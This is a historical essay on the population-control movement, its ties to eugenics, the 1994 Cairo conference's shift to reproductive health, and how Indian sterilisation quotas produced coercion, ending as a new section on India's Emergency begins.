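# The reframing of population control as reproductive health

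## The population movement and the question about Cairo

From the 1950s onwards, a loose movement of private foundations, demographers, aid agencies and governments tried to slow population growth in poor countries, chiefly by spreading contraception. Some of its founders came from the eugenics movement, and in some countries officials pursuing its goals sterilised people by force. In September 1994, at the United Nations' International Conference on Population and Development in Cairo, 179 governments adopted a Programme of Action. This non-binding document made women's health and rights, rather than demographic targets, the focus of population policy. After Cairo, people in the field largely stopped speaking of population control and began to speak of reproductive health. Scholars and practitioners still disagree about how much else changed.

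### The terms

Eugenics aims to improve a population's heredity by influencing who has children. The sociologist John Iceland writes in *Why has low fertility become a polarized issue?* (2026) that the American movement was near its peak in the early 1930s. Its supporters wanted more births among people they deemed fit, such as upper-class families of old American stock, and fewer among others.

In 1798 Thomas Malthus, an English cleric and economist, argued that population would always press on the food supply, and the remedy he favoured was late marriage. His nineteenth-century successors, the neo-Malthusians, also believed that overpopulation caused poverty, but they wanted the poor to have contraceptives, as Stevenson and Kähler (2023) explain in *Population-control movement*. In its modern form, neo-Malthusianism is the view that rapid population growth causes poverty or environmental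 harm and that birth control should slow it. Merchant and Grace (2024), in *Attending to history in climate change–demography research*, separate an economic version, common among demographers after 1945, from an environmental version that appealed more to natural scientists. Both versions concern population size and require no opinion about heredity, though many people in the early movement had opinions about both subjects.

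Population control is policy that aims to change the size or make-up of a population. The phrase now usually implies coercion, but in the twentieth century people who wanted to limit population growth used it freely to describe their own work, as Senderowicz and Nandagiri (2025) note in *Thirty years of 'strange bedmates'*. Family planning provides contraception and advice so that people can choose how many children to have and when.

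Reproductive health, the wider aim that governments adopted at Cairo, covers contraception, safe pregnancy, sexual health and the freedom to decide on childbearing. The Programme of Action defines it as complete physical, mental and social well-being in everything relating to the reproductive system. PRB's *What Was Cairo?* (2004) points out that this definition goes well beyond preventing illness and death. Reproductive rights are the right to decide on childbearing without coercion and to have the means to do so. Part of that right predates Cairo, since a United Nations human rights conference proclaimed in 1968 that parents may decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have and when. *Can the International Conference on Population and Development Programme of Action* (Brown and Hardee, 2024) traces its reaffirmation at each of the population conferences that followed.

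All of these ideas can lead to the same clinic. A nurse who fits an intrauterine device (IUD) might work for a programme whose sponsors want to reduce births among people they think unfit, to slow national population growth, or simply to give the patient what she came for. The device and procedure are the same in each case, but the programmes differ in who chose the goal, what happens if the patient says no, and what the nurse's superiors count at the end of the month. People with very different motives could therefore work together on contraception, and an outsider has trouble telling from a clinic's existence which motive prevails.

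### Why population growth alarmed governments

The alarm had a real cause. World population grew from one billion in 1800 to 2.5 billion in 1950, and then to 6.5 billion by 2005, according to *Human population growth and the demographic transition* (Bongaarts, 2009). The demographic transition is the long shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, and the population grows quickly until birth rates follow. The transition was slow in Europe and North America. In Africa, Asia and Latin America, immunisation and antibiotics arrived within a few years of the Second World War, and death rates fell extremely fast while women continued to have about six children each. Average life expectancy in these regions rose from 41 years in the early 1950s to 64 half a century later. Growth in Kenya and Uganda peaked at nearly four per cent a year, enough to double a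 population within two decades.

The National Academies' *World Population Problems* calculated that at two per cent growth a year, the world would hold more than 150 billion people within two centuries. Since that could not happen, either the birth rate had to fall or the death rate had to rise again. The calculation is correct, but it does not show how soon birth rates would fall without intervention, which was the question that mattered for policy.

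Fear of communism intensified the worry. In 1951 Warren Weaver, who directed natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation, listed hunger and expanding population among the enemies of human welfare, along with the recklessness of people who had nothing to lose and might embrace new political ideologies. Foundation officials also felt guilty, because critics had accused the foundation of curing disease only to leave people to starve, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Deseret News (2026) counts at least six popular books on the subject in the two decades after the war, before the biologist Paul Ehrlich published his bestseller *The Population Bomb* in 1968.

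Two American scholars, Coale and Hoover (1958), gave governments the economic reason to act that they had lacked. *Population Growth and Economic Development in Low-Income Countries* took India as its case and compared two futures over thirty years, one in which birth rates stayed high and one in which they fell. According to E. E. Hagen's review, published soon after the book, India's population would grow from 384 million in 1956 to 775 million in 1986 if fertility did not change. If fertility fell steadily to half its starting level, the population would grow by only 53 per cent, to a little under 590 million.

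The argument builds on a standard growth formula of the time:

growth in income per head = *s*/*k* − *n*

Here *s* is the share of national income that people save, *k* is the amount of capital needed to produce one extra unit of yearly output, and *n* is the rate of population growth. In the plain formula, one extra point of population growth lowers growth in income per head by one point. Coale and Hoover argued that the drop would be larger, because population growth also affects *s* and *k*. Families with more children spend more of their income and save less, so *s* falls. The country also has to put more of its investment into housing, schools and clinics, which they assumed would yield less output than factories and roads, so *k* rises. Middlebury College's *Relation to Harrod-Domar Model* explains both steps.

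Suppose a country saves 12 per cent of its income, needs three units of capital for each unit of output, and has a population growing at 1.5 per cent. Total output grows at 4 per cent and income per head at 2.5 per cent. If population growth rises to 2.5 per cent and nothing else changes, income per head grows at 1.5 per cent. If saving also falls to 10.5 per cent and the capital requirement rises to 3.5 units, total output grows at only 3 per cent and income per head at 0.5 per cent. Hagen called this result the climax of the book: with slower population growth, India would have both a higher income per head and a larger total output in 1981.

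The argument depends heavily on its time horizon, because over twenty-five or thirty years most of the additional people are children, who eat and need schools but do not yet work. Hagen noticed that Coale and Hoover had left out two points in favour of faster population growth, one of them that extra workers would get more output from each machine, but he judged both too small to matter over that period. He was probably right. The argument is weaker on the fall in saving, which Coale and Hoover assumed and did not measure. Merchant and Grace complain that demographers used this single simulation to persuade heads of state across the poorer world that development required lower fertility. They cite research from the 1980s that found no automatic relationship between population growth and economic growth, because the effect always depends on institutions. Other researchers still credit falling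 fertility with part of Asia's later boom. The 1958 argument was respectable as a conditional forecast for India but much weaker as a law for every poor country, which is how many officials came to use it.

### The organisations and the conferences

Five organisations and the US aid agency recur throughout this history. John D. Rockefeller 3rd founded the Population Council in November 1952, after failing to interest his family's foundation in curbing population growth. The Council spent much of its early money on paying for people from developing countries to study demography. In the same month, in Bombay, birth control campaigners led by Margaret Sanger of the United States and Dhanvanthi Rama Rau of India formed the International Planned Parenthood Federation (IPPF), a union of national associations. The Margaret Sanger Papers Project's *Birth Control Organizations* lists a member of the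 Eugenics Society among the IPPF's senior officers. The Ford Foundation helped to pay for the Population Council and worked for many years on family planning in India. The Rockefeller Foundation financed demographic research but preferred agriculture, which caused less controversy, until it opened its own population programme in 1963. The United States set up its Agency for International Development (USAID) in 1961, which had an Office of Population by the end of the decade. UNFPA, now the United Nations Population Fund, grew out of a trust fund that Secretary-General U Thant established in 1967.

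The US government was slow to support population control. In the late 1950s General William Draper, who chaired a presidential committee on foreign aid, took up Coale and Hoover's argument and proposed spending aid money on limiting fertility. President Eisenhower disavowed the idea, and President Kennedy suggested leaving it to private donors such as Ford. According to Stevenson and Kähler, regular federal funding began only in 1965, under President Johnson. Within about ten years, government support for family planning was common. Senderowicz and Nandagiri cite a 1976 United Nations survey in which 95 of 150 governments directly supported family planning programmes. All 55 governments that considered their country's fertility too high were in what the UN called less developed countries.

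The United Nations held five conferences on population over forty years. The table's data come from the UN's record of the meetings, except for the number of governments at Cairo, which comes from UNFPA.

| Conference | Who met | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rome, 1954 | Scholars | Plans for better data on developing countries and for regional training centres |
| Belgrade, 1965 | Mostly experts | Analysis of fertility as a part of development planning |
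| Bucharest, 1974 | Governments, 135 of them | World Population Plan of Action |
| Mexico City, 1984 | Governments | Endorsement of most of the 1974 plan, with additions |
| Cairo, 1994 | Governments, 179 of which adopted the final text, with a large presence of non-governmental organisations | Programme of Action |

Governments had disagreed about population for twenty years before Cairo, and their positions had shifted during that time. At Bucharest, many delegates from developing countries resisted the emphasis on birth control, and the slogan people remember is "development is the best contraceptive". By 1984, developing countries had become more worried about rapid growth, while the American delegation called the economic effect of population growth neutral on balance.

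### Three accounts of what happened at Cairo

The most familiar account is that Cairo ended population control. PRB, an American organisation that publishes on population, called the conference a turning point after which policies aimed at population control were no longer acceptable in most countries. The public health scholar Ana Langer wrote in 2006 that Cairo "signalled the end of the so-called population era". But PRB also qualifies its account. It describes governments' responses to growth as dramatically different from those of a decade earlier, "in particular, their public stances", and adds that the delegates expected better health and firmer rights to lower fertility anyway. Governments may therefore have changed their public stances without changing their policies, and lower fertility may have remained a goal.

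Senderowicz and Nandagiri argue that Cairo gave population control a better vocabulary. In their view, feminists and neo-Malthusians compromised because both wanted wider access to contraception, and organisations on both sides later wrote about empowerment and rights in nearly the same words. Meanwhile, they argue, lower fertility among poor women in Africa and South Asia remained a main goal of many projects. Critics such as Betsy Hartmann had warned that the compromise would give neo-Malthusian aims a palatable cover. This is called co-optation, in which those criticised adopt a critic's language without making the change the critic sought. Senderowicz and Nandagiri state that their critical essay is not a systematic review of the literature, so their examples are stronger evidence that co-optation can occur than of how common it is.

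Malcolm Potts, a family planning specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes nearly the opposite complaint. His *Getting family planning and population back on track* (2014) argues that the policy world abandoned a real problem after Cairo: family planning budgets fell, the decline in fertility stalled in countries such as Kenya, and population dropped out of discussions of development and climate. Potts does not defend compulsion, and in a 1969 lecture he called the drift towards it dangerous and unnecessary. That these changes followed Cairo does not prove that Cairo caused them, since he also blames religious conservatism, donor fatigue and competition from spending on HIV and AIDS. Brown and Hardee argue more mildly that the Programme of Action kept its concern with population, but later readers dropped it.

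If Potts is right, how much was lost depends on population forecasts. He used United Nations projections that ranged from 6.8 to 16.6 billion people in 2100. The UN's 2024 projection, which Iceland reports, has the total peaking at 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then declining slightly, so the high end of that range now looks unlikely. The concern is more current for particular countries, since more than a tenth of the world's countries and areas, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, still have fertility of four or more births per woman.

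The complaints that neo-Malthusian aims flourished after Cairo and that they were abandoned are hard to reconcile unless they describe different places. Both could hold if global budgets shrank while the surviving programmes kept pursuing numerical targets.

### Five tests

Senderowicz and Nandagiri distinguish a rhetorical shift from a substantive one. The distinction is useful, but "substance" is too broad to check against evidence until it is broken into parts.

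Before Cairo, many programmes set targets for the number of contraceptive users or sterilisations that an official or health worker had to reach. Some added incentives, such as a payment for accepting sterilisation, or disincentives, such as the loss of a benefit for refusing. A substantive change would mean that governments and donors had prohibited these practices in laws, instructions and funding conditions. Signing the Programme of Action is weak evidence that they did, because the document is not binding.

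A ministry can abolish targets while district managers go on pressing clinic nurses for results. The sign to look for in clinics is contraceptive coercion, meaning pressure or force to start or keep using a method. This includes refusing to remove an implant or an IUD when a woman asks. A programme that no longer forces women to start but still won't help them stop has changed less than its managers may think.

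Spending data can help test both views. If donors and governments really adopted the wider aim, they should have spent more on safe childbirth, the treatment of infections and the other services on the Cairo list. If they funded the same programmes under new names, that would support the view that only the vocabulary changed. A collapse in funding for contraception would support Potts, but only if Cairo caused it.

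How programmes measure success matters because staff work towards what their funders count. Funders might count new users, births avoided, or people who got what they wanted, including those who wanted no contraception. One popular measure is unmet need, the share of women who, by survey definitions, want to avoid or delay pregnancy but use no modern contraceptive. Such a measure can replace a target, but it can also become a target itself.

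The last kind of evidence concerns who leads the organisations and how they describe their past. It includes whether women's health advocates gained real authority or only a place at the conference, and whether institutions with eugenicists or forced sterilisations in their history acknowledge them. This evidence is the easiest to find but also the easiest to overrate, because a board can disown a founder without changing anything its clinics do.

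## How eugenics and population control were connected

Eugenics and population control were linked by people who worked in both movements, money that passed between their organisations, and ideas that members of both held. Historians have found documents for each of these links, but disagree about how much the links explain. A membership list can show that a man belonged to two societies, but historians need letters, minutes and accounts to establish what he did with his position in either.

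### Margaret Sanger's search for allies

The American birth control movement began on the political left. Margaret Sanger was a socialist and a member of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, when she founded the magazine *The Woman Rebel* in 1914 to spread knowledge of contraception. Eugenicists at that time mostly disliked contraception. They expected prudent, educated couples to use it and the reckless poor to ignore it, so they thought legalising it would lower the quality of the population. President Theodore Roosevelt had already accused well-to-do women with small families of "race suicide".

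Sanger first asked the women campaigning for the vote for help. *Feminists and neo-Malthusians* (Hodgson and Watkins, 1997) describes how she asked fifty prominent women in 1915 to state publicly that they believed in birth control and practised it. They told her to wait until women had the vote. Carrie Chapman Catt, a leader of the suffrage campaign, refused to lend her name to Sanger's American Birth Control League and called the reform too narrow and "too sordid". Even after American women won the vote in 1920, the National Woman's Party and the National League of Women Voters would not support her.

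By then Sanger had changed her arguments and her allies. She had fled the country in 1914 to escape prosecution under the obscenity laws, and after her return she wrote less about capitalism and more about how birth control would reduce poverty and the number of "defective" children. She broke with the left in 1917. She asked the sociologist Edward Alsworth Ross to write neo-Malthusian articles for her new journal, and she recruited two men with eugenic views to the League's board: the eugenicist C. C. Little and Lothrop Stoddard, whose 1920 book *The Rising Tide of Color Against White World-Supremacy* described faster-growing "colored" races overwhelming the white one. Sanger told poor families that having fewer children would make them healthier and better off, and she told the wealthy that improving the race required giving the "less fit" easier access to contraception.

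Hodgson and Watkins attribute this change at least partly to her need for allies, and the repeated refusals support their view. But tactics do not explain everything she said. In 1926 she proposed a bonus or a yearly pension for "obviously unfit parents" who let doctors sterilise them. She listed poverty among the conditions that she thought demanded birth control. During the 1930s, when the example of Nazi Germany was turning Americans against eugenics, she could have helped her cause by distancing herself from the eugenicists, but she never did. Unlike some of them, she never accepted that a state might force women to bear children. She most likely believed much of what she told her eugenicist allies.

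The alliance also required the eugenicists to change their minds. During the 1920s contraception became so common among the families they approved of that they stopped fearing its legalisation, since this would now mainly extend it to everyone else. The American Eugenics Society endorsed Sanger's campaign in 1933. Not all eugenicists agreed. In 1932 the palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn prepared a speech for an international eugenics congress recommending "birth selection" in place of birth control, according to The New York Times' report *Birth Control Peril to Race, Says Osborn* (1932). But by 1940 the sociologist Henry Pratt Fairchild found the two movements "almost indistinguishable". Male professionals now led the birth control federation and were calling for more babies from the fit. In 1942 the movement adopted the name Planned Parenthood, which, as Hodgson and Watkins point out,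 drew attention to families and children and away from women and sex.

### The meeting at Williamsburg

In 1952 John D. Rockefeller 3rd invited thirty-one scientists, demographers and birth control activists to a two-day meeting in Williamsburg, Virginia, sponsored by the National Academy of Sciences. The meeting led to the founding of the Population Council five months later. *Between Quality and Quantity* (Ramsden, 2001) reconstructs both events from the Council's records and Rockefeller's papers. The guests included the geneticist H. J. Muller and Frederick Osborn, the leader of the American Eugenics Society, who both considered hereditary quality the most important population problem. A memorandum Rockefeller received before the meeting nonetheless classed the eugenicists as moderates compared with the keener birth control activists and conservationists.

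Participants at the meeting decided that population growth was the more urgent problem. Marshall Balfour, a Rockefeller Foundation official, argued for dealing with quantity first and perhaps moving on to quality after some progress, a position that postponed the eugenic aim without rejecting it.

The Council's charter went through a similar revision. Rockefeller's first draft included the aim that, within every social and economic group, parents of above-average intelligence, personality and affection should have larger families than the rest. His aide Don McLean had copied the passage from the back cover of *Eugenical News*. Thomas Parran, a Catholic and former U.S. surgeon general, objected. He asked who would decide which parents were above average in affection and warned that readers could mistake the passage for a Nazi doctrine of a master race. Parran rewrote the passage but did not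 want to drop the subject. The final charter committed the Council to research on both the quantitative and qualitative aspects of the American population.

Osborn was the Council's vice-president from 1952 to 1957 and its president from 1957 to 1959, according to Ramsden's *Confronting the Stigma of Perfection* (2006). Rockefeller was the first president, although some accounts, such as Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller III Births the Population Council*, say Osborn was. The error matters little, because Osborn was also executive vice-president for part of his tenure and had a large say in what the Council funded.

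The IPPF had a similar connection in Britain. The psychiatrist C. P. Blacker was honorary secretary of the Eugenics Society from 1952 to 1961 and helped to set up the IPPF, according to Wellcome Collection's *Blacker, Carlos Paton FRCP (1895-1975)*. He was an active eugenicist. *Defective data* reports that in 1931 he found a surgeon willing to sterilise a man who had written to the Society for help, and that members of the Society's council paid for the operation. The eugenics and population movements therefore clearly shared people, including at the top of two of the population movement's most important organisations.

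### Where the money went

Before the war, money and effort moved from eugenics to the study of population. Frederick Osborn, a wealthy man who had taught himself demography, did much to establish the subject as a social science as a trustee of the Milbank Memorial Fund and other foundations. The historian Emily Klancher Merchant, summarising her research for Big Think, also describes leaders of the eugenics society funding demographers. In Britain, the Eugenics Society failed to get a sterilisation bill through Parliament in 1931. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) recounts how it then gradually turned from campaigning to supporting population research.

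After 1952 the funding reversed direction, and the Population Council gave the American Eugenics Society office space in New York and financial support, according to the American Philosophical Society's *A Guide to the Genetics Collections at the APS*. Ramsden's earlier paper reports that the Council helped to pay for the society's conferences and its journal, *Eugenics Quarterly*, and financed fellowships in medical genetics, research on twins and studies of how intelligence related to fertility. The largest eugenic project for which he gives a sum was a survey of doctors' opinions about contraception and sterilisation, conducted for the Human Betterment Association of America. The association's president had written to Rockefeller that contraceptives would never work for "the morons and the ignorant, irresponsible group", for whom he recommended voluntary sterilisation. Osborn advised Rockefeller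 that the association was now quite respectable, and the Council gave $30,000 and then another $20,000.

These were small sums for the Council. $50,000 is about 1.5 per cent of the roughly $3.35 million in early gifts from Rockefeller and the Ford Foundation listed by Philanthropy Roundtable. Ramsden agrees that the grants were modest but thinks they mattered to the eugenics society because they helped it enrol leading scientists. Dudley Kirk, who directed the Council's demographic division, and the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky were both presidents of the society in the 1960s. The payments are good evidence that the Council knowingly supported eugenics for more than a decade, but weak evidence that eugenicists decided how it spent the rest of its money.

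In 1958 Osborn told Christopher Tietze, a physician who studied contraceptive methods, that the Council should not do this kind of work itself or be directly associated with it. Foundations gave generously, he explained, because they saw the Council as a scientific body that stayed out of practical applications. He conceded that Tietze might find the distinction semantic. The Council was already financing Tietze's committee, so the separation protected its image more than it limited its activities.

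### From quality to quantity

Population experts used "quality" for the traits, usually hereditary, that they thought desirable in a people, and "quantity" for its numbers. After 1945 they turned from quality to quantity for several reasons. The crimes of Nazi Germany had discredited programmes to remove the unfit. The American baby boom, in which educated couples had more children than before, made "race suicide" seem an outdated worry. Governments wanted advice about rapid population growth in Asia. Demographers also wanted recognition as objective scientists, and eugenics had become an embarrassment. In 1945 the demographer Kingsley Davis told readers of a volume on world population that it omitted quality because there was no space for it and it was not relevant.

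Osborn adapted to the new priorities, though he had begun to revise eugenics earlier. Time's *Eugenics for Democracy* described his new "environmental" eugenics well before the war ended. He rejected the claim that some social classes were genetically superior, and he wanted eugenics to work through voluntary choice. If everyone had contraception and the state supported families with housing, nurseries and maternal care, he expected capable parents to choose more children and less capable ones to choose fewer. He argued in 1953 that such a policy was acceptable whatever the truth about heredity, because more children would grow up in good homes either way. Eugenicists and welfare reformers could therefore support the same measures without agreeing about heredity.

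Ramsden's later paper describes how demographic surveys gave Osborn a way to pursue eugenic aims without raising the eugenic question. Blacker called the general strategy "crypto-eugenics". In 1968 Osborn wrote, "Eugenic goals are most likely to be attained under another name than eugenics." The American Eugenics Society followed this advice in 1972 by renaming itself the Society for the Study of Social Biology.

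Under this accommodation, Osborn secured limited funds for medical genetics by accepting the demographers' view that global growth came first. That looks more like a bargain than a capture of the population movement, and the demographers gained more from it. Osborn's own opinions had changed less than his public statements. In 1966 he wrote that science had thoroughly disproved the superiority of Anglo-Saxons. Twelve years earlier, as *Christianity and Eugenics* points out, he had written a "Eugenics Credo" in which he criticised social scientists for encouraging the belief that all races are the same, and treated racial mixture as generally harmful.

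The concern with quality largely shifted to rich countries. In *This Crowded World*, a book for general readers that Osborn prepared with the Council's help in 1960, he named growing numbers as the world's main population problem, but added that industrialised countries had a different one, because less intelligent and less educated families might have too large a share of the children. In a 1954 memorandum he had argued that family planning in the United States needed a more complicated philosophy than lowering the birth rate, since some parents ought to have large families and others small ones. Dwight Eisenhower held a cruder version of this view after his presidency. Connelly's *Seeing beyond the State* (2006) quotes his complaint that the government was slowing growth among responsible families while its welfare payments rewarded "the ignorant, feeble-minded or lazy" for having children.

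Some programmes also continued to select people by class and race, though their organisers gave other reasons for it. In the early 1960s the Council paid for a project in which the demographer Donald Bogue tested ways of persuading poor families in Chicago to use contraception. Most of the people he wanted to reach were Black or Puerto Rican. Bogue and a colleague said they were using the city's slums as a "laboratory" and hoped to export the methods. In 1965 Frank Notestein, by then the Council's president, wrote to Rockefeller recommending a programme that offered contraception to women who had just given birth. He presented it as a way to reduce births among poor and badly educated people without stirring up "the hornet's nest of ethnic and color discrimination". The programme concentrated on hospitals that served poor districts such as Harlem and the lower Bronx.

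Ramsden warns against concluding that eugenic or racist motives drove these projects. Bogue rejected biological explanations of high fertility and attributed it to social conditions and attitudes. The warning is fair. Moses and Stone argue more broadly in *Eugenics and Genocide* that historians need to distinguish eugenics from racism, because many interwar eugenicists cared mainly about supposedly inferior members of their own group. But Bogue also described the migrants he wanted fewer of as "incompetents", and he justified his work as preventive welfare, much as eugenicists had called theirs preventive medicine. The families he wanted to have fewer children were also largely the ones that earlier eugenicists had chosen.

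Abroad, population control selected people by nation. The Council's founders worried about the growth of Asian populations and the genetic make-up of Western ones. This treated the two groups unequally, but a fear of famine or communism was enough to make someone worry about growth in Asia without believing that Asians were inferior.

### Two histories and their critics

Matthew Connelly's *Fatal Misconception* (2008), the best-known history of population control, treats eugenics as part of that history. He had linked the two in a 2006 article, arguing that campaigns to restrict migration, improve heredity and reduce births all explained social problems in biological terms, assumed that societies should reproduce by design, and dealt with people as populations rather than individuals. He adds that activists and private organisations usually led and governments followed, which would explain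 why it was so hard to tell who controlled the whole movement and why nobody had to answer for it.

Times Higher Education's review of Connelly's *Fatal Misconception* (2008) praises him for not describing a conspiracy and notes that he portrays Sanger as a tragic and heroic figure who used every ally available. The reviewer objects to the distrust of international bodies that Connelly takes from this history, since at least as many population controllers seem to have been nationalists as internationalists. A much more hostile reviewer, Steven Mosher of the Population Research Institute, which campaigns against population control, would have preferred a plainer tale of Western imperialism. In *The Population Bomb*, his review in First Things, he rejects Connelly's treatment of the Catholic Church as another institution that manipulated fertility, arguing that a priest who preaches against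 contraception is not comparable to an official who sterilises people by force. He also denies that population control ended at Cairo.

Mosher has a strong religious and political interest in the argument, but he has found a real weakness in Connelly's book, which defines population control as any attempt to influence the demographic behaviour of others. Under so broad a definition, eugenics and family planning campaigns are connected regardless of the historical evidence. The definition helps compare their methods, but it cannot prove that one grew out of the other.

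Ngai (2015), in a review also titled *Fatal Misconception*, reports a second criticism from the sociologist Kevin McQuillan, who doubted that the little-known officials in Connelly's book could have had so much effect on national policies. Ngai, then a student, supports this doubt by noting that China's leaders had recognised a population problem by 1970, while the IPPF did not visit until 1977. This is a good reason to doubt that Western organisations started China's policy, though they could still have funded or approved it later.

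Merchant's *Building the Population Bomb* (2021) is about the narrower question of how scientists came to see population growth as a problem. She traces the economic and environmental theories of overpopulation to rival approaches that appeared in the United States in the 1920s, when eugenics was at its height. In her account, the demographers Osborn supported were not Malthusians at first, and older supporters of eugenics kept Malthusian ideas alive between the wars. Merchant (2021) explains in a short piece about the book that Notestein regarded high fertility in poor countries as a symptom of stalled modernisation until the late 1940s, when he began to call it the cause. He also came to think that new contraceptives could lower fertility.

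Eugenicists supported both the demographers and their environmental rivals, which makes the inheritance from eugenics more complicated than in Connelly's account. Merchant (2022), in *Environmental Malthusianism and demography*, criticizes other historians for ignoring the quarrel between the two groups and so making scientists look more united than they were. If she is right, eugenicists' support cannot explain what either group concluded, because both groups had it and reached opposite conclusions.

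Reviewers have been kinder to Merchant than to Connelly. The reviewer in *Cold War History* called her analysis meticulous (*Building the population bomb*, 2024). The reviewer in the *Journal of Interdisciplinary History* accepted that demographers have much to answer for, but objected that capitalism, whatever its faults, had allowed the world to reach eight billion people without a critical problem (*Building the Population Bomb by Emily Klancher Merchant*, 2023). That objection concerns the causes of poverty and environmental damage and does not challenge her evidence about who funded whom.

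### What a eugenic origin proves

Critics of population programmes have often based their arguments on the programmes' origins. Shortly before the Cairo conference, the Irish geographer Seamus Grimes argued in *The ideology of population control in the UN draft plan for Cairo* that the draft agreement could be fully understood only through the history of the population control movement, which he began with Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, in 1883. C-Fam, a conservative group that lobbies at the United Nations, uses the same history against reproductive rights today. Its *New Book Exposes Eugenics Mandate in Reproductive Rights Agenda* draws on Connelly's book and on Blacker's remarks about crypto-eugenics, though Connelly himself supports access to contraception and abortion.

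Tracing population control to eugenics gives an incomplete history, because Malthus wrote about overpopulation 85 years before Galton's book. It also risks the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating the origin of a belief as proof that it is true or false. Whether a higher birth rate reduces a country's savings depends on households and investment, not on whether the economist studying it belongs to a eugenics society. A connection to eugenics also doesn't make a practice wrong by itself. Bashford (2012), in *Epilogue*, follows eugenics after the war into genetic counselling, medical genetics and infertility research, and few people would close a fertility clinic because of that history.

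Genetics is a helpful comparison because it developed alongside eugenics and shared many of its institutions, yet geneticists still disagreed about eugenics. Aylward and colleagues compare three presidents of the British Genetics Society. R. A. Fisher supported eugenics throughout his career, J. B. S. Haldane attacked its class prejudice but kept some of its hopes, and Lionel Penrose opposed it on scientific grounds. Penrose held the Galton chair of eugenics at University College London at the time, and he asked the university to change the title.

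Eugenic origins matter when they continue to shape an organisation's work, as the Population Council's charter shows. The sentence about superior parents disappeared in 1952 and had no further effect, but the commitment to study "qualitative" aspects stayed, and the Council was still making grants in that field in 1965. A historian can therefore trace the eugenic aim from the charter to the Council's spending. Similar evidence for a later programme would be a rule, a funding condition or a way of choosing patients that its staff had inherited and never reconsidered.

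An organisation's origins also affect how far outsiders should trust its description of itself. Since Osborn and Blacker advised their colleagues to pursue eugenic aims without using the word, the word's absence from a later document is weak evidence that the aim had been dropped. But their advice does not prove that a particular programme was secretly eugenic. If leaving the word out counted as evidence of guilt, no document could clear anyone. Judging a programme therefore requires looking at its conduct, such as whom it approached, what it offered them and whether they could refuse.

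Grimes's own article contains better evidence than Galton in NSSM 200, a study of population growth in poor countries that the US National Security Council completed in December 1974. In it, officials advised that the United States could reduce suspicions of imperialism by repeatedly asserting its concern for the right of individuals to choose the number of their children, and for the development of poor countries. This advice, given twenty years before Cairo, is direct evidence that a government thought the language of rights could help protect its reputation. But the interests the officials had in mind were political stability and access to raw materials, which a critic looking only for eugenics would have missed.

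## How population targets led to coercion

Most governments that coerced people in the name of population control came to it through a series of administrative steps, without having planned to at the start. Experts forecast a catastrophe by a certain date. The government set a target for a lower birth rate and calculated how many people would have to use contraception to meet it. Ministries divided that number among provinces, districts and clinics until each nurse or teacher had a quota. Superiors rewarded workers who met the quota and stopped the pay of those who did not. The workers then pressured the people least able to refuse, such as a labourer who needed his day's wages or a family that needed a ration card. Hardly anyone involved had to favour force, because each person only had to pass on the demand.

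### The forecast of catastrophe

Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) made the best-known forecast, that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever emergency programmes governments began. Astral Codex Ten's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* quotes his proposal to sterilise every Indian man with three or more children, for which he thought the United States should have offered helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors to train the staff. "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause," he wrote. He also defended making food aid conditional on population control, although he wanted large amounts of economic aid as well.

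Powerful people held milder versions of this view. In May 1969 Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, compared population pressure to the threat of nuclear war and warned of disastrous famines, according to the newspaper Dawn. Unlike Ehrlich, he wanted people to decide for themselves whether to use contraception.

Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, which Mao Zedong's policies caused, had killed several times as many. New varieties of wheat and rice, with more fertiliser and irrigation, raised harvests faster than Ehrlich had thought possible. He had written that no emergency programme could prevent the disaster, which makes it hard to credit his warning with preventing it. In the summer of 1976, at the height of its sterilisation campaign, India's government held about 17 million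 tons of grain but had proper storage for only 12 or 13 million, according to the World Bank's *Travel briefs, India 01* (1976).

Astral Codex Ten blames Ehrlich's ideas for several million forced sterilisations in India, but this does not fit the dates well. India began its family planning programme in 1951 and was setting targets before Ehrlich's book came out. President Johnson, whom the essay counts among Ehrlich's supporters, had already put pressure on India in 1965. The book is better evidence of what a respected scientist could recommend in public without losing his standing.

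Forecasts of this kind still made coercion easier to justify. If millions of people are about to starve, a forced operation can look like the smaller harm, and a deadline rules out slow remedies such as schooling. India's health minister, Karan Singh, argued this way in a 1976 statement that Potts quotes. He said that time was pressing and the country could not simply wait for education and economic development to lower fertility, so it needed a "direct assault upon this problem".

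### From a birth rate to a quota

India had built most of its quota system by then. *India's Population Policy* (Gulhati, 1977), a World Bank staff paper that gives its author's personal views, describes how it worked. The government wanted to reduce the birth rate to 25 per thousand people, from a little over 40 in the 1960s. In 1966 it set a deadline of 1975–76, which it later postponed twice. The family planning department used this goal to calculate how many people in each state should use each contraceptive method every year. The states divided their numbers among districts, the districts among health centres, and the centres among individual workers. Orders went down this hierarchy, but very little information came back up. A worker's quota therefore depended on calculations made in Delhi and had little to do with how many local couples wanted an operation.

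Well before 1975, workers who missed their quotas could lose their pay or their jobs. Many responded by telling villagers where to get contraceptives without mentioning the side effects. They also looked for the easiest recruits. In a survey of seven districts in Uttar Pradesh in 1968–69, 62 per cent of vasectomised men had wives aged 38 or over, at least five children, or both. Sterilising such men did little to lower the birth rate, but each operation counted in full towards the quota. The records were also unreliable. According to official figures for one district, 14 per cent of the sterilised men were over fifty, but an on-the-spot check suggested 49 per cent.

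India had also paid people to accept sterilisation since the late 1950s. In 1968 a man received 10 to 30 rupees for a vasectomy, depending on the state. Organisers of mass vasectomy camps in Kerala later raised this to 86 and then 114 rupees, which the Association for Asian Studies' *India, the Emergency, and the Politics of Mass Sterilization* equates to almost a month's salary. Officials called the payments compensation for lost wages and inconvenience. Gulhati replied that sums so large relative to a poor household's budget could not realistically be called compensation. *Contraceptive sterilisation* describes Simcock, an Australian doctor who learned to perform vasectomies in Bombay a few years before the Emergency. She spoke of "hookers" and of people "snatching" men for the operation, apparently without concern about consent.

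### India's Emergency

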